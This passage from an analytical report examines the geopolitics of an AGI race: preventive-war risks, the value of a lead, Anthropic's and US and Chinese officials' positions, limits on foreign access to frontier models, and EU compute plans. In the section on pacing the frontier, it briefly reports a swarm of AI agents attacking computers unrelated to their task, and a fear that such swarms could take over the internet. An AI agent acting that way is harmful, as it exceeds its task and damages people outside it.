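This kind of cooperation is also harder to sustain if companies keep new models secret for a while, as American companies already do, because one can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

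### A state that is about to lose

Pausing and racing are not the only choices. A state that expects to lose could also try to stop the winner by force.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing undermines itself. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. But a rival that knew about this advantage would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and would have reason to attack before the project was finished. It might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even a small number of nuclear weapons, hoping that the war would stay limited.

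On these assumptions, a state can race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals do not understand the stakes, it can keep the project secret, or its rivals believe they can win. The first condition contradicts the argument for racing. Secrecy is unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centres. Rivals will believe they can win only if the race is close, in which case the leader might lose.

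The claim that a late starter has no time to catch up can therefore make the world more dangerous if the late starter believes it. Suppose a government values being dominated by its rival at −100 and an attack, including the risk of escalation, at −40. If an attack would certainly stop the rival, attacking is the better choice once the government thinks its chance of being dominated otherwise is above 40%. If the attack has only a 50% chance of working, that threshold rises to 80%. A government that expects to catch up in time will be below these thresholds, but one that thinks it needs ten years and has only three may not be.

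China is the obvious concern, but Katzke and Futerman also mention Russia. Russia has no chance of winning an AI race soon, so it cannot reassure itself that it might, and it and the United States have the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. Most other outsiders either depend on American protection or lack the means to attack.

Katzke and Futerman see two further dangers. A decisive military advantage would require very fast progress, and developers are most likely to lose control when progress is that fast. And a government that could dominate other countries could also dominate its own citizens, so an American victory might end American democracy. They conclude that rational states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to, as in the Trust world.

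Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival's AI programme, although states have started preventive wars for fear that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and many policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a programme, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless.

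But they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis rather than accept a shift in the balance of power. An attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips and China claims it. A rival's AI is also harder to assess than its missiles, so two governments could each believe they were ahead or about to lose.

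The timing of the danger is disputed too. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. A short timeline would leave governments less time to recognise the threat and then to calm a crisis.

### Would winning bring dominance?

Most of these arguments depend on the first state to reach superintelligence gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Without that advantage, a state that comes second has less to fear, so it has less reason to race or attack.

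In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that being first is enough to dominate rivals. Racing makes sense if some level of AI lets its owner dominate anyone at the level below. But the advantage may depend on the size of the lead. For example, a state at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29.

They give several reasons why a large lead would be hard to get. More compute and data bring diminishing returns, so catching up is easier than moving ahead. Theft could also erase a lead. Companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. A rival facing defeat might also sabotage the leader's data centres. And factories will matter as much as algorithms if military strength continues to depend on large numbers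 of drones and other weapons.

They acknowledge that recursive self-improvement could postpone diminishing returns and make a large lead possible, which would weaken their argument. Theft also helps only a state that has the chips and skills to use what it steals, and China has these to a much greater degree than most outsiders.

They illustrate the debate with payoffs for two states. In the usual argument for racing, each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They reduce the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, but this alone does not make restraint stable, since racing against a restrained rival still yields 4 instead of 3. If winning brought less than dominance and the 4 fell to 2, each state would prefer to hold back as long as the other did.

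Even great superiority may not be enough to control another country. Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to impose the governments it wanted. Mateusz suggests that a race could end without anyone gaining a decisive advantage, in something like the Cold War's nuclear stand-off. The three wars are imperfect comparisons, because a state can dominate a rival by disarming it, without governing it.

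In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks what the leader would do after winning by a year. Its victory would show everyone else that AGI is possible and urgent, so they would start racing too. The leader could hack rival programmes, bomb them, share its AI to placate its rivals, or enjoy a year of rapid growth while they caught up. Gwern doubts that a government would carry out the aggressive options, and argues that advocates of racing should say which one they intend to use.

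After 1945, the United States had to decide whether to use its nuclear monopoly to stop rivals from building their own weapons, and it let the monopoly expire. A state that reached superintelligence first might have better options, such as disabling a rival's weapons without killing anyone, but nobody knows yet whether it would. If the leader is reluctant to use its lead against rivals, a late starter loses less by reaching superintelligence a year later.

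Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes that the leading country use its lead to improve safety. A country two years ahead could slow down during the most dangerous period and still finish first. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this, since a larger lead in the model lets the leader take more precautions. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes China would not attack in the meantime and that the American government would choose to use its lead this way.

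### When a probable loser should still invest

An outsider can have a reason to invest even if it thinks it will probably be too late. Its programme makes a difference only if AGI arrives late, so the case for investing depends on how likely that is and how much the outsider would gain if it happened.

Suppose a five-year programme costs $100 billion. It is worth $400 billion more to the state than relying on foreign AI if it finishes before AGI arrives, and nothing otherwise. With the short-tailed forecast used earlier for illustration, the programme has a 30% chance of being ready in time. Its expected net value is 0.3 × 400 − 100 = $20 billion, so the state should invest even though the programme will probably fail. With the long-tailed forecast, the chance is 45% and the expected net value is $80 billion. The state breaks even if the chance of finishing in time is 25%.

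But fairly small changes reverse the answer:

| Change to the example, with a 30% chance of finishing in time | Expected value |
|---|---|
| None | +$20 billion |
| Even with enough time, the programme has only a 50% chance of reaching the frontier | −$40 billion |
| Good foreign AI is widely available if AGI is late, so having its own is worth only $300 billion | −$10 billion |
| The programme provokes sanctions or sabotage that cost $50 billion if AGI is early | −$15 billion |
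| Chips and staff are still worth $40 billion if AGI is early | +$48 billion |

The third row describes a particular problem for outsiders. If AGI takes a long time to arrive, other countries' models will probably have spread widely by then, so a state that can buy or download them gains less from building its own. The second row matters because a late date also gives the leaders more time, and a programme that never reaches the frontier gains nothing from the delay.

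The state should also compare the programme with other ways to spend the money. If spending $100 billion on adopting foreign AI returned $130 billion regardless of when AGI arrived, it would be a better investment than the programme. The state can reasonably ignore the futures in which AGI comes early only if it has no other way to improve its outcome in them.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend a similar approach for the United States. The country would make its AI systems more resilient, prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons and keep its long-term options open, rather than try to win the race. These measures are useful whether AGI arrives in three years or fifteen, and an outsider could copy many of them.

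The state could also invest in stages. Suppose it spends $20 billion now on sites, grid connections and staff, and the other $80 billion in two years only if AGI still looks distant. If by then it can tell reliably whether the programme would finish in time, the expected value rises from $20 billion to 0.3 × (400 − 80) − 20 = $76 billion. If it recognises only half of the cases in which AGI will come too early, the expected value is $48 billion.

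Tan's puzzle is relevant here. The leaders cannot easily follow the standard advice to wait, because each fears that the other will get ahead. An outsider with no chance of coming first has no lead to protect, so it can take the advice more seriously. It still has to begin the slowest steps early, because waiting two years to apply for electricity adds two years to its programme.

Investing on these grounds may also be harmful if many states do it, even if it is sensible for one. If ten outsiders invested, there would be ten more developers, and a pause would need agreement among more parties.

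### Tabletop exercises

Equations leave out panic, pride and confusion, so researchers also ask people to act out an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants face an emergency for American security or the American economy that is also a sign that AI is starting to transform the world. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads a discussion of what the emergency means and how the United States should respond.

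A war game can reveal gaps in a plan or information that officials would need but do not collect. It is less useful for showing how a nearer expected date for superintelligence changes behaviour. The designers choose when the crisis happens and what technology exists, and a single scenario doesn't show how the same group would act if the date were later. A fair test would give similar groups the same crisis with different timelines and count how often they raced, negotiated or attacked.

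Even then, the results would be weak evidence about real governments. Participants know that nobody will die if they escalate, and they have hours to think about a situation that officials might face for months. Americans imagining how Beijing would react may also reproduce their own assumptions about China.

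## How Washington and Beijing reason from the date

War games are only guesses at how officials would behave, but officials and AI executives often discuss timing in public. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues from the expected date of powerful AI more openly than most. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote in January 2026 that China was several years behind the United States in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI would very likely fall within those years. He saw no reason to help China's AI industry in the meantime.

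### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, turned this reasoning into a policy programme. It predicts that transformative AI will have arrived by 2028 and describes two worlds that could result. The company uses "transformative AI" to mean a "country of geniuses in a data center", which is closer to AGI than to superintelligence.

In the first scenario, the US government stops chip smuggling, cuts off Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres and curbs distillation. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. A breakthrough that American companies release in 2028 reaches China in 2029 or 2030. In the second scenario, the government does too little and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China deploys its slightly weaker models faster in its economy and armed forces, and sells them cheaply abroad.

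Anthropic thinks 2026 will probably prove to be the best chance for American AI to break away, and warns that the opportunity may not last long. Like the AI Futures Project, it expects an advantage in chips to become a lasting advantage in models as AI does more of the research.

A lead of 12 to 24 months is an ambitious target. China was about seven months behind in May 2026, so its best models matched American ones from October 2025. The American lead would grow to 12 months by May 2028 if China made 19 months of American progress in those two years, about 80% of the American pace. It would grow to 24 months only if China made seven months of American progress in that time, less than a third of the American pace.

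ChinaTalk estimates that even if all copying ended, China would be only 13 to 14 months behind, the lower end of Anthropic's range. Any larger lead would have to come from compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, estimates that ten times as much compute gives a lead of one to two years. The United States already has roughly that compute advantage, but copying probably hides much of its effect.

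Anthropic expects a continuing contest over models, adoption, exports and political stability, and says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. But it expects a large lead to reinforce itself by attracting allies and talented researchers. It also argues that a close race would push companies to release models without proper safety measures.

### How far the United States can slow down

By September, Amodei (2026) was worried that American companies were themselves going too fast. His first reason, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over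 the entire internet.

He proposed that each company admit independent evaluators, that companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and that governments then try to coordinate with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Competition from China also limits how far democracies can agree to slow AI development. Amodei argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Yet he also thinks the world needs an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability. A seven-month lead is too short for that delay, so he wants the United States to widen its lead with chip controls and measures against distillation while its companies slow down.

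The rule may be too strict, because it assumes that China's catch-up time equals its lag. The AI Futures Project estimates that catching up would take about a year, which would cover the lower end of what Amodei wants. ChinaTalk adds that each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so American companies could give up a large share of their chips and lose less ground than one might expect.

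Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the real American advantage is having nine times as much AI compute as China, not a few months' lead in research. The United States would still have those chips after a slowdown, and as AI improves they can do the work of more researchers, employees and soldiers. Parrack also discusses a possible weakness, that China might pool its chips while the United States could not.

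On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. He still wants to keep the chip controls while seeking an understanding with China. According to Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also supports three bills to tighten chip controls and says the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

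The precautions so far are small compared with the American lead. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, a delay that could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, it has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and it wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve future ones. Under that rule, a company that finished two frontier models a year would wait up to six months in total, almost as long as the American lead. The loss should be smaller than that, since researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

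### What Anthropic stands to gain

Anthropic has a commercial interest in much of this. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that the company was already winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Limits on distillation protect its main product, chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and a speed limit on all American companies could help the leader stay ahead.

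Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before the sequel. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had already disclosed the training delay to investors in October. Nobody outside the company can check the original schedule. The share price rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

None of this makes the forecast wrong. In the prospectus, Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures could slow it down relative to its competitors and reduce its revenue. This warning is somewhat better evidence of what the company believes than an essay is, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

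### How large a lead is enough?

On a trip to Washington, Qian repeatedly heard that tighter controls on China would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down. Qian asked how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. In practice, people seemed to think that a larger lead is always better.

Amodei's target has become less definite. In February 2025 he wanted a two-year lead over China, part of which the United States would spend on safety, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic asked for a lead of 12 to 24 months. By September, Amodei wanted the lead to be "as large as possible".

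Qian thinks the problem is psychological. China has trailed on general capability tests all year, but each time somebody points this out, others reply that China has more engineers, electricity or data. Qian finds these advantages much weaker than they look:

- Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as American ones.
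- China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it.
- Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so companies in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. If a new Chinese advantage can always justify delaying regulation further, the United States will never feel far enough ahead to slow down.

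It is possible to estimate how large a lead would be enough, however. If the lead is meant to allow a slowdown of one or two years, China must need at least that long to catch up, plus a margin for error. Advocates of a larger lead could commit to slowing down once it reaches that size. Anthropic's 12 to 24 months happens to match the year or two that Amodei wants for safety work, but the company has not promised to stop widening the lead at that point. In its favourable scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028.

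In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what the United States should be ahead in. A better benchmark score is not the same as a cyberweapon that the other side cannot stop, and China could lead in factories and robots while the United States leads in models. Like Katzke and Futerman, Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could provoke China to act first, for example against Taiwan or American AI companies.

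### Trump and Bessent

The Trump administration talks more about the stakes of the AI race than about when it will be won. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump said in September, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express. These remarks resemble the third premise of the argument against late starters, that coming second is worthless, but neither man said when anybody would win. Trump also dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax", so he agrees that the stakes are high but does not accept the danger that worries Amodei.

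Trump and his former AI adviser, David Sacks, have described the American lead in AI differently. In January, Trump said the United States was leading China "by a lot". *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) rated this half true because experts put the lead at a few months. Sacks put it at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours.

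The Trump administration's chip policy has not consistently been based on a short timeline to superintelligence. In December 2025, Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. An article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, defended looser controls, arguing that the case for strict ones depends on superintelligence being close and that AI progress seemed to have plateaued. Progress has since sped up, which removes that reason for looser controls. In November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened controls by restricting remote access to advanced chips.

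The administration now uses "super intelligence" as its name for all AI, so the word's use in American statements doesn't show what officials expect. After the two presidents met in September, the White House said Xi Jinping had also agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

### What Chinese officials say

Chinese leaders acknowledge extreme risks from AI but give no date for them. At a national AI conference in July 2026, Xi said AI should always be under human control. He then called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a veiled criticism of American chip controls, according to a Wall Street Journal story in Mint.

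China's internet regulator was more specific in its 2025 safety framework, which warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humanity for control. This is close to what American researchers fear from superintelligence, but the framework says only that it might happen "in the future". The one prominent date in Chinese policy is 2030, the target the government set in 2017 for making China a world leader in AI, as Transformer notes.

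In September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, state security minister Chen Yixin published an article describing AI as the core engine of a new technological revolution and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. He listed the threats AI poses to Communist Party rule, infrastructure, data and the military, especially if foreign adversaries exploit it. A day later, a foreign ministry spokesman called American proposals to slow down "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook for holding back a rival. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes a passage in which the state newspaper Global Times accused the United States of trying to protect its monopoly on advanced technology.

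Amodei proposed a slowdown that would keep China in second place, together with chip controls that would push it further behind. Beijing had reason to object whether it expected superintelligence in 2029 or 2060.

### Do Chinese companies expect superintelligence?

Many American observers think that China expects useful, perhaps human-level AI, but not superintelligence. According to a strong version of this view in Astral Codex Ten, China plans to spend ten years catching up in chips, accept models one or two years behind in the meantime, and win by putting AI into robots, drones and factories faster than the United States. A state that believed in recursive self-improvement would be more worried about being two years behind.

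Some evidence supports this. A Council on Foreign Relations article describes a growing argument among Chinese technologists and officials that large language models are not the most strategic path for AI, though it calls the argument self-serving. Some engineers at China's leading AI companies told the Wall Street Journal that an existential threat still seemed distant. In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Hanania finds it odd that a government so willing to suppress potential harms is not trying to slow AI research. One explanation is that the government does not see much danger yet.

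But the view is too simple for Chinese companies. In July, Tang Jie told employees of Zhipu AI, also known as Z.AI, that the company would spend the next two years working on AI systems that can improve themselves. He also promised billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions. At Alibaba's annual cloud conference in September 2025, chief executive Eddie Wu described AGI as only a starting point and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Both men also had an incentive to impress investors. Tang's project runs until mid-2028, the year by which Anthropic expects transformative AI, but this doesn't mean that he expects the project to succeed by then.

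China's lag may explain part of the difference in mood. Qian told the Wall Street Journal that people in American companies may see more dangerous things because their models are more advanced, and that Chinese researchers do not have the same habit of studying AI's effects on society. Amodei dates the recent acceleration to about the summer of 2026. If Chinese companies are seven months behind on the same path, they would notice something similar in early 2027.

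When Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that finds security flaws automatically, Chinese officials were alarmed and pushed domestic companies to match it. Zhipu said in August that it had done so. Stalin likewise made the atomic bomb his highest priority only after Hiroshima had shown that it worked. If Chinese leaders respond to demonstrations rather than forecasts, their present calm is weak evidence of how they would react to a more dramatic American breakthrough.

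### Why a patient strategy could make sense

If superintelligence is decades away, China has good reasons to concentrate on adopting AI and developing domestic chips. Adoption raises output now, domestic chips would eventually free China from American export controls, and being a few months behind in the meantime does little harm.

If superintelligence arrives in 2029, China's chip factories will be too late. Robots and factories that run on older AI might still be useful, but a rival with far better AI could design better machines or disable China's. China would also have used its scarce chips to serve customers rather than to do research.

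A state can prefer patience without being sure that superintelligence will come late. Suppose China sprints by concentrating everything on frontier models, neglecting adoption and chip factories. Compared with a patient strategy, it loses 40 units of benefit if superintelligence comes late and gains 20 if it comes early. Sprinting is then worthwhile only if the probability of an early date is above 40/(40 + 20), or 67%. If China has too few chips for a sprint to achieve much, and the gain is only 5 units, the threshold rises to 89%. China could therefore think an early date quite likely and still choose the patient strategy.

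Anthropic partly agrees that the strategy could work. It considers model quality most important, but in its unfavourable scenario China gains the advantage by adopting slightly weaker AI faster. That scenario requires China to stay within a few months of the frontier. The strategy looks riskier if the lag grows to two years, or if AI starts improving so quickly that even a few months make a large difference.

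### The talks in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026, Trump and Xi met for the third time that year, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. They had agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. In Shenzhen, Xi again called for cooperation against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

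Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). But Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

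The governments did not settle their dispute over chips. The American restrictions on remote access came out three days before the meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

A communication channel and human control of weapons are useful whether superintelligence is three years away or thirty, but neither slows development. If both leaders expected to lose control of AI within a few years, they would probably discuss limits on how fast it advances. But they may have avoided such limits because compliance would be hard to check. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering everyday questions.

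### Public words and private beliefs

All these speakers have reasons to sound more or less worried than they are. A company that wants chip controls benefits from predicting an early date, and a president who wants rapid growth benefits from calling the danger a hoax. A Chinese official who wants American chips has reason to say that controls do not work, and Anthropic suggests that Chinese officials and state media who call the controls futile are probably trying to influence American policy. The same suspicion applies to Anthropic's own publications. Transformer concludes that some people who promote the idea of a race are sincere, while others want government contracts or looser regulation.

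People within a government also disagree. The Straits Times attributes the latest American chip restrictions to divisions within the administration, so one official's statement may not reflect government policy, let alone the president's private view.

Decisions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of a government's expected timeline than speeches are. In 2025 Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 chips after Washington had agreed to sell them. A government that expected superintelligence within three years and wanted to build it first would probably have bought every chip it could get. An American government that expected a decisive advantage by 2028 would probably not have offered China the better H200. Both governments acted as if they had more time than Amodei thinks.

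Even these decisions have other explanations. Beijing may have distrusted American hardware or wanted to guarantee customers for Huawei, and Trump may have wanted a trade deal. If Beijing ordered competing companies to pool their chips, that would be a stronger sign that it expects superintelligence soon, because pooling would disrupt the adoption that a patient strategy depends on.

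## What outsiders can do: build, buy access, bargain or seek restraint

The United States and China can influence when superintelligence arrives, but states without a frontier developer mostly have to plan around a date that others set. In 2026, those states also learned that they could lose access to the best models within hours.

### Who could use the best models in 2026

In April, Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a public release would be dangerous. It gave a preview to about 50 organisations so that they could fix their software first. The core group was 12 American technology companies, according to The Decoder. Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Mythos, and only Germany's confirmed it was in talks with Anthropic.

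Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that the European Commission still had no access to Mythos in May, after four or five meetings with Anthropic. The White House opposed sharing the model more widely. But OpenAI offered the EU its own cybersecurity model, so competition between American companies partly made up for the exclusion. Britain did better because its AI Security Institute had a record as a skilled tester, and Anthropic let it evaluate the Mythos preview in April.

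On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Business Today (2026), citing the Financial Times, lists France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea among the countries.

Ten days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, the company switched both models off for everyone. Officials apparently believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

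The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models. The department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, at the government's request.

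According to The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*, no American government had restricted foreign access to AI models so broadly before. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the U.S. order "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped the United States would not use this leverage. Gomez sells an alternative to American models, but some members of the European Parliament reacted similarly and spoke of a "kill switch".

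The legal basis for restricting foreign access to frontier models remains unclear, because export controls apply to things that cross a border, while a frontier model stays on its developer's servers and foreigners use it over the internet. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that nobody has settled what counts as an export when a model is used this way. An outsider therefore cannot easily predict when it might lose access.

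Even Britain missed out in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the British institute test it first. Comparable American organisations did get access, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This may have been a one-off, since the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shortly before. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects more such exclusions and thinks any British AI strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "is unserious".

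The same month, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported in June that ENISA would soon join the programme. Its testing began five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos, a delay nearly as long as China's lag of about seven months. For the most sensitive uses, an outsider that depends on American permission may be hardly better off than one that uses Chinese models. It is much better off for ordinary uses, because Anthropic has sold Fable 5 worldwide since July and its older models were available throughout.

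### What the European Union is doing

The European Commission announced a Frontier AI Initiative in October 2025 and asked a forum of experts to advise it. In July 2026 the Commission's AI Office published the views of more than 100 of them. They warned that the next one to two years "could be decisive" in whether Europe reaches a position of strength (European Commission, *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness*, 2026). The report does not represent the Commission's official position, and many of the experts come from European AI companies and investors, who would benefit from more support.

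The experts considered computing infrastructure and energy the most urgent priorities for the next two years. They also wanted more capital for growing companies, clearer copyright and data protection rules for training data, and a few high-risk investments where Europe could lead. They did not expect European models to replace American ones soon, and they advised the EU to work out what leverage it has and cooperate with other countries in the same position.

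The EU is also paying for its own model. On 19 June, a week after the American order, the European Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters that works in all 24 official languages. The Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) associates this scale with the world's most advanced systems. But DeepSeek V3 already had about 670 billion parameters in 2024, so size alone will not put the model near the frontier.

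The prize in the Frontier AI grand challenge is up to 2.5% of the computing time on the EU's shared supercomputers for one year, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026). The EU is setting up 19 "AI factories" on this network, and the largest has about 25,000 advanced processors. Even if all 19 were that large, 2.5% would be only about 12,000 processors, and the real figure is probably far lower.

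A much larger project is the "AI gigafactories", which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced in February 2025. The call for tenders opened in July 2026. It covers four data centres with at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three with at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The planned budget is €30 billion, with up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and the rest from private investors. The EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, and most of the remaining EU money depends on the 2028–2034 budget, which member states have not agreed.

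If each chip equals about four H100s, the average for Nvidia's 2026 output, the seven sites would have about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. That is twice the present capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American cluster, but a single site with 100,000 chips would have only a third of Colossus 2's capacity. Agence Europe reports that each of the four medium-sized sites has to install only 25,000 chips in the first phase.

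Tenders for the EU's AI gigafactories were originally due on 12 November 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for the medium-sized sites to 4 February 2027 because governments needed more time to approve their budgets. The deadline for the large sites is now 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

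The Commission wants to choose the winners in early 2027, and each site should open within 18 months of signing its contract. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, called the delay very regrettable and hoped projects could start within a year, according to Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*. A consortium that signs in spring 2027 would have to open by late 2028, and one that signs at the end of 2027 by mid-2029. On a three-year timeline, that leaves six to fifteen months for training.

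Companies also doubt they will find enough customers. Few European firms want to rent chips to train their own models, according to Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. Industry experts estimate that 70% of demand is for running models, but the rules require each site to reserve half its capacity for training. Public money will cover about a third of the chips' cost but nothing for buildings, staff or electricity.

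### The Europe 2031 scenario

Europe 2031, a scenario that several European AI researchers, investors and policy analysts published in June 2026, argues that plans on this scale are ten to a hundred times too small. It describes how Europe could lose control of its future in five years:

- In 2027, criminals use a freely available model as capable as Mythos to launch a wave of ransomware. Organisations that had switched to weaker European AI suffer most. The United States and China then ban open frontier models, which makes Europe more dependent on closed American ones.
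- In 2028, Washington pressures the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling older chipmaking machines to China. Other EU members offer little support, and Europe gets nothing in return.
- In 2029, compute becomes so scarce that the United States rations frontier AI by country. Most of Europe has its allocation from American cloud companies halved, and the EU cannot agree on trade retaliation.
- By 2030, the leading American AI company is buying struggling European carmakers and turning their plants into robot factories. Unemployment and debt rise, and the EU begins to break up.
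- In 2031, Europe drifts towards China, and Washington demands control of ASML. Europe can become an American protectorate, side with China or accept isolation.

The authors conclude that "time is short" but that Europe can still change course. They want European countries to build tens of gigawatts of data centres with American companies in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI. They also recommend a coalition with countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, labour laws that make it easier to adopt AI, and heavy investment in robotics.

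Their urgency comes from their timeline. If rationing begins in 2029 and a large data centre takes one to four years to build, construction has to start almost immediately. Their target is 15% of the world's AI compute by 2031, or about 55 gigawatts. At $30–44 billion per gigawatt, the extra capacity would cost roughly $1.6–2.3 trillion, about 45 to 70 times the gigafactory budget. The claim that Europe is doing far too little therefore depends on the case for that target.

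Part of the story came true sooner than expected. Its website was online by 11 June 2026, the day before the real American order. But that order lasted less than three weeks and had nothing to do with a compute shortage, so it confirms that Washington can withhold models, not that it will ration them permanently.

### A bet on several assumptions

Weiler (2026), in *Europe 2031*, a response to the scenario of the same name, objects that the scenario's gripping story hides value judgements and guesses. Weiler thinks other stories are just as plausible. In one, Europe weakens its environmental and labour standards to attract data centres, yet American companies still control the models. In another, frontier advances leak so quickly that losing access to the newest model does little harm. Weiler also fears that a huge European build-out would speed up the development of dangerous AI, and criticises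 the scenario for treating the race as inevitable when Europe could be trying to stop it.

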